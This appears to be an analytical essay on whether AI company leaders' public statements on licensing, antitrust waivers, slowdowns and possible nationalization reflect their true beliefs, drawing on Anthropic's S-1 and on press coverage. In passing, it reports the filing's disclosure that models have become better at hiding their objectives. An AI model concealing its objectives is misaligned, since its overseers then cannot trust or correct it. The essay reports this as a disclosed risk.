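A large company that wants to burden smaller competitors has an incentive to describe frightening dangers and ask for licences and expensive tests. Altman asked for licences in 2023, and Amodei and Demis Hassabis both proposed compulsory testing in the summer of 2026. When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

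All three men would have exempted models below some threshold, so the rules would not burden a start-up far from the frontier. The burden would be heaviest for a company that had just reached the threshold and had a frontier developer's costs without the revenue. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass tests before release, but Anthropic then campaigned mostly for transparency laws until 2026. A company looking for protection would not be expected to do that. A cynic could reply that Anthropic was a small challenger in 2023 and an industry leader by 2026, so it began to push hard for binding rules just when protection had become valuable. This is hard to rule out, but Amodei's stated reason, that Claude Mythos Preview made the danger concrete, explains the timing equally well.

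Opposing regulation can also serve a company's interests. Mark Zuckerberg's warnings about centralization suit Meta at least as well as Amodei's proposal suits Anthropic. Meta plans to release open weights, which nobody can recall once they are out, so a power to block or reverse releases would hurt Meta more than a company that only offers its models online.

The wish for protective rules doesn't explain talk of nationalization, because licensing can protect a large company but nationalization takes it away from its owners. A leader who used fear to get a licensing law would need to frighten officials enough to pass it, but not enough to make them take over.

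Antitrust law gives the companies another reason to seek help from the federal government. Competitors that agree to slow development may be breaking the law, even if they do so for safety. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

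A leader seeking antitrust relief would say that the law is getting in the way of safety. Amodei's request fits this, but Altman's remark weakened the case for a waiver that might also have benefited OpenAI. A joint slowdown could save every developer a lot of money, which is why such agreements raise antitrust concerns, but it could also reduce the risk of a disaster. We can't tell from the request alone which mattered more to Amodei, though asking for a narrow waiver counts slightly in his favour. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

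Companies that slow down because a law requires it are on much safer legal ground than companies that agree among themselves to do it. So an executive who wants slower development has a reason to ask the government to set the pace, even if they don't expect it to take over. Because the lawsuit treats public remarks as part of the alleged agreement, an executive at one of these companies who keeps calling for a slowdown is now taking a legal risk.

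Leaders can also use the government to damage a competitor, so we would expect them to tell officials that a rival is disloyal or that its model is dangerous. Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5 looks like an example, but Amazon also had a lot to lose. According to Roytburg, it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, had committed up to $25 billion more, and owed more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter to the company. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argued that Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models and so wouldn't be hurt much if the leading developer had a setback. Some reports said that Amazon took the problem to Anthropic before going to the White House, which would fit an honest warning better. Because Amazon had incentives both to harm Anthropic and to protect it, we can't infer its motive from them.

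Altman's behaviour in February is more informative. He said that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control", which made his competitor look unreasonable. But he also opposed the ban on Anthropic, from which OpenAI stood to gain, and asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same terms as OpenAI. Both went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, though he also had a self-interested reason to do them, since a precedent set against Anthropic could later be used against OpenAI.

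Satya Nadella's warning about an economy run by three firms serves Microsoft's commercial interests. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and would have a weak bargaining position if only a few developers survived.

### Engineers and investors

Top AI researchers can choose where they work, and many of them dislike military projects, so companies competing for them have good reason to stress their independence and what they would refuse to do. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House improved its reputation with the engineers it was trying to recruit. Refusing the Pentagon's terms was still expensive, given the billions of dollars in lost business that Anthropic attributes to the supply-chain label, but the recruiting benefit offset part of the loss. The refusal is therefore a less clear example of a statement against interest than it first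 appears.

A reputation for safety can attract people who then hold the company to it. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of that reputation, has said the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

Recruitment also gives leaders a reason not to welcome a takeover. Employees at a secure government site would need security clearances, and the June export controls showed that foreign employees could lose access to their own company's best model. Altman's support for a government project therefore goes slightly against his interest in recruiting. Alex Karp has less reason to worry about this, because Palantir's business is openly built on work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and people who object to that are unlikely to apply.

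Investors want to hear that AI will be enormously powerful and that the company will keep the profits. A government takeover would threaten those profits, so a leader who is raising money has a reason to play it down. Altman's remark that nationalization doesn't seem "super likely" is what this incentive would lead him to say. It could still be true, but it is hard to distinguish from reassurance. Amodei's 2024 suggestion that Anthropic might one day hand over the most dangerous parts of its models is harder to explain by this incentive, because it meant giving up part of what investors had paid for.

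After the June order, investors had to take the government more seriously. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg. He argued that anyone who invests trillions in something powerful enough to frighten people should expect the government to take an interest. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model and foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours, but Commerce took 18 days to lift the controls completely.

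It isn't obvious what an executive should say to reassure investors about this. Mathews (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that some of Anthropic's backers held opposite views of the dispute. An investor who wanted the company to give in and one who admired it for refusing would have reacted differently to the same speech.

At the beginning of June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Days later it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the timing. A company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars does not usually propose slowing its own industry. The suggestion went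 against Anthropic's interest as a seller of shares, but the conditions made it much less risky, since few people expected them to be met soon.

Karp may be right about nationalization, but he risks far less by predicting it than Altman or Amodei would, even though he runs a company with public shareholders. If the state took over the frontier developers, Palantir's shareholders would keep their shares, and the government would still need software for using the models. His March warning also put pressure on AI developers to work with the military, which would help Palantir.

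The statements that most harm the interests of the heads of frontier developers are about abuses of power, the treatment of a competitor, and the need for binding rules. None of them is a forecast that the government will take over AGI development.

### Are the companies inviting nationalization?

In early June 2026, David Sacks argued that AI companies invite nationalization when they compare AI to nuclear weapons while racing to build it. No government lets a private company own nuclear weapons, so people who accept the comparison will naturally want the state to take charge.

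Sacks is right about both the comparison and the race. Amodei wrote that month that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Sacks has his own interests, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in AI generally do better when the public is calm about it.

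Anthropic responds to the complaint about racing by arguing that it would achieve little by slowing down alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The argument is reasonable, but if every developer makes it, none of them will slow down.

Amodei thinks rules should become stricter as the danger grows. According to Axios, he thinks pre-release testing and similar measures have "a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum". If AI is becoming as dangerous as he says, keeping quiet would leave officials to find out later, with less time to react. That is a good reason for him to keep warning people, but it doesn't refute Sacks's prediction, because an honest warning can still persuade a government to nationalize.

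Other critics say the warnings are a form of marketing. In *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, Tangermann wrote of Amodei's January essay that AI leaders profit from frightening investors, because the industry can then offer itself as the remedy. Bloomberg reports that critics have long called this "doom marketing". In 2024, Altman simply denied the related charge of regulatory capture, which gives outsiders nothing to check.

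The marketing charge has some merit, since saying that a model could break into almost any computer network also advertises how good the model is. But marketing explains some warnings much better than others. A company gains little by telling customers that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, or that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed both in its S-1. Talk of a government takeover is even worse marketing, since no business wants to depend on a supplier that the state might seize or shut down.

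### What Anthropic tells investors

The State of AI suggests a way to test whether talk of existential risk is marketing. Such talk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, but the company can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. Under US securities law, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact that investors needed. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

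Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages are risk factors, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company acknowledged that even people "within our organization" hold this concern. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible.

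The warning remained in the prospectus after legal review, though in a milder form, which is some evidence that it was not just marketing. But a company that had publicized the danger for years could hardly leave it out, because investors could later quote the chief executive's statements against the company.

The filing is blunter about politics. Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", without naming Trump, who had mocked Amodei the month before as a "perfect little angel". Stanciuc lists the disputes and risks it mentions:

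- the court case over the supply-chain designation
- a possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls
- an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission
- the White House's framework for reviewing models before release
- antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

Reports on the prospectus had appeared more than three weeks earlier. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company said the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors about changes in policy. Anthropic's warnings are less routine than most, because the government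 had already blacklisted it and forced two of its products off the market.

In June, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models, and in an October filing his company told investors that government review of its models was a business risk. These positions are compatible, since someone can want a rule and still admit that it will cost money. Because the filing makes that cost explicit, his June proposal looks more like a statement against his own interest.

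### Does the filing mention nationalization?

Two articles about the filing leave it unclear whether Anthropic has told investors that the government could take it over. Nolan's article has a section headed "A fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalization", which implies that Anthropic disclosed nationalization as a risk. But Porcaro writes that the filing "may be missing a particular risk", namely that the US government might try to seize control of the company at a steep discount. Both could be right if Anthropic mentioned nationalization in general terms without describing a takeover at such a discount, though that is only a guess.

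Porcaro's method depends on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. He starts with the simple example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation", so it could take the whole company for about $200 million. It could also take only 51% of the shares, for $102 million, and still appoint and dismiss the directors.

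At Anthropic, control is almost completely separate from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of stock. The Class T stock belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gives it the power to elect a majority of the board. A single Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither class has any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro thinks the government would still have to pay something for these shares, because control of Anthropic has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking.

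The Class T stock alone would let the government choose most of the directors. It would probably want the Class F share as well because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Because of these special shares, a government that bought half of Anthropic's ordinary stock could not run the company, but one that seized the special shares could.

Porcaro acknowledges that this would be a novel legal approach and that a court might be sceptical. Shareholders would sue, though he thinks their claims might be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may put its mission ahead of profit, and according to the filing, the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. The government might also need approval from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills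 on his own authority. And engineers could leave, which is a serious problem for anyone who seizes an AI company for its expertise.

Porcaro thinks that other AI companies where a small part of the stock carries control have the same weakness. Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. The government could buy his shares for much less than the whole company would cost, but they have an enormous market value, unlike Anthropic's special shares. Porcaro argues that the government could seize control this way, but he thinks it may be unlikely to do so any time soon.

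### Why risk factors contain no probabilities

Even a clear reference to nationalization would reveal little about how likely Anthropic thinks it is. US rules require a company to discuss the important factors that make its shares risky, but don't normally require it to estimate the odds. To decide whether a possible event is important enough to disclose, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Losing the whole company would be so serious that lawyers might disclose the risk even if they thought the chance was 1%.

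Companies also have more reason to include a risk than to leave it out. Investors have grounds to sue if a company omits a risk and the event happens, whereas including a risk that never materializes only adds a few lines to a very long document. If the company gave a specific probability, investors could later argue that it had evidence for a higher one. Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. So companies write in their risk factors that something "could" or "may" happen, and readers can't tell a remote possibility from one that worries the board.

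The details of past government actions in a company's filing are usually more informative than the list of possible future ones, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened. The prospectus of SpaceX, which covers xAI, would be a useful comparison. A nationalization warning that appeared in both SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings would probably be standard legal caution, while one that appeared only in Anthropic's would suggest that its lawyers saw a particular danger.

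### How much can reassurance tell an outsider?

Suppose a chief executive says that the future is "partnership, not takeover". If most leaders have a reason to say this, the remark may reveal little about what the executive expects.

Before hearing the remark, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader privately expects a takeover. Leaders who expect one have reason to hide it from investors and officials, so 60% of them say "partnership, not takeover" anyway. Among leaders who don't expect one, 80% say it. Out of 100 leaders, the result would look like this:

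| | Say "partnership, not takeover" | Don't say it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately expect a takeover | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Don't expect a takeover | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the 76 leaders who make the remark, 12 expect a takeover, so hearing it should lower the outsider's estimate only from 20% to about 16%. Of the 24 who don't offer this usual reassurance, 8 expect a takeover, so its absence should change the estimate more, raising it from 20% to about 33%.

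The result depends on how willing leaders are to say something they don't believe. If only 10% of those who expected a takeover would talk about partnership, the remark would lower the estimate to about 3%. Hearing the leader repeat it at every conference would barely change the estimate further, because the incentive to say it is the same each time. The calculation also concerns only what the leader believes, which may be wrong. Altman presumably believed in 2023 that Congress would regulate advanced AI, and it didn't.
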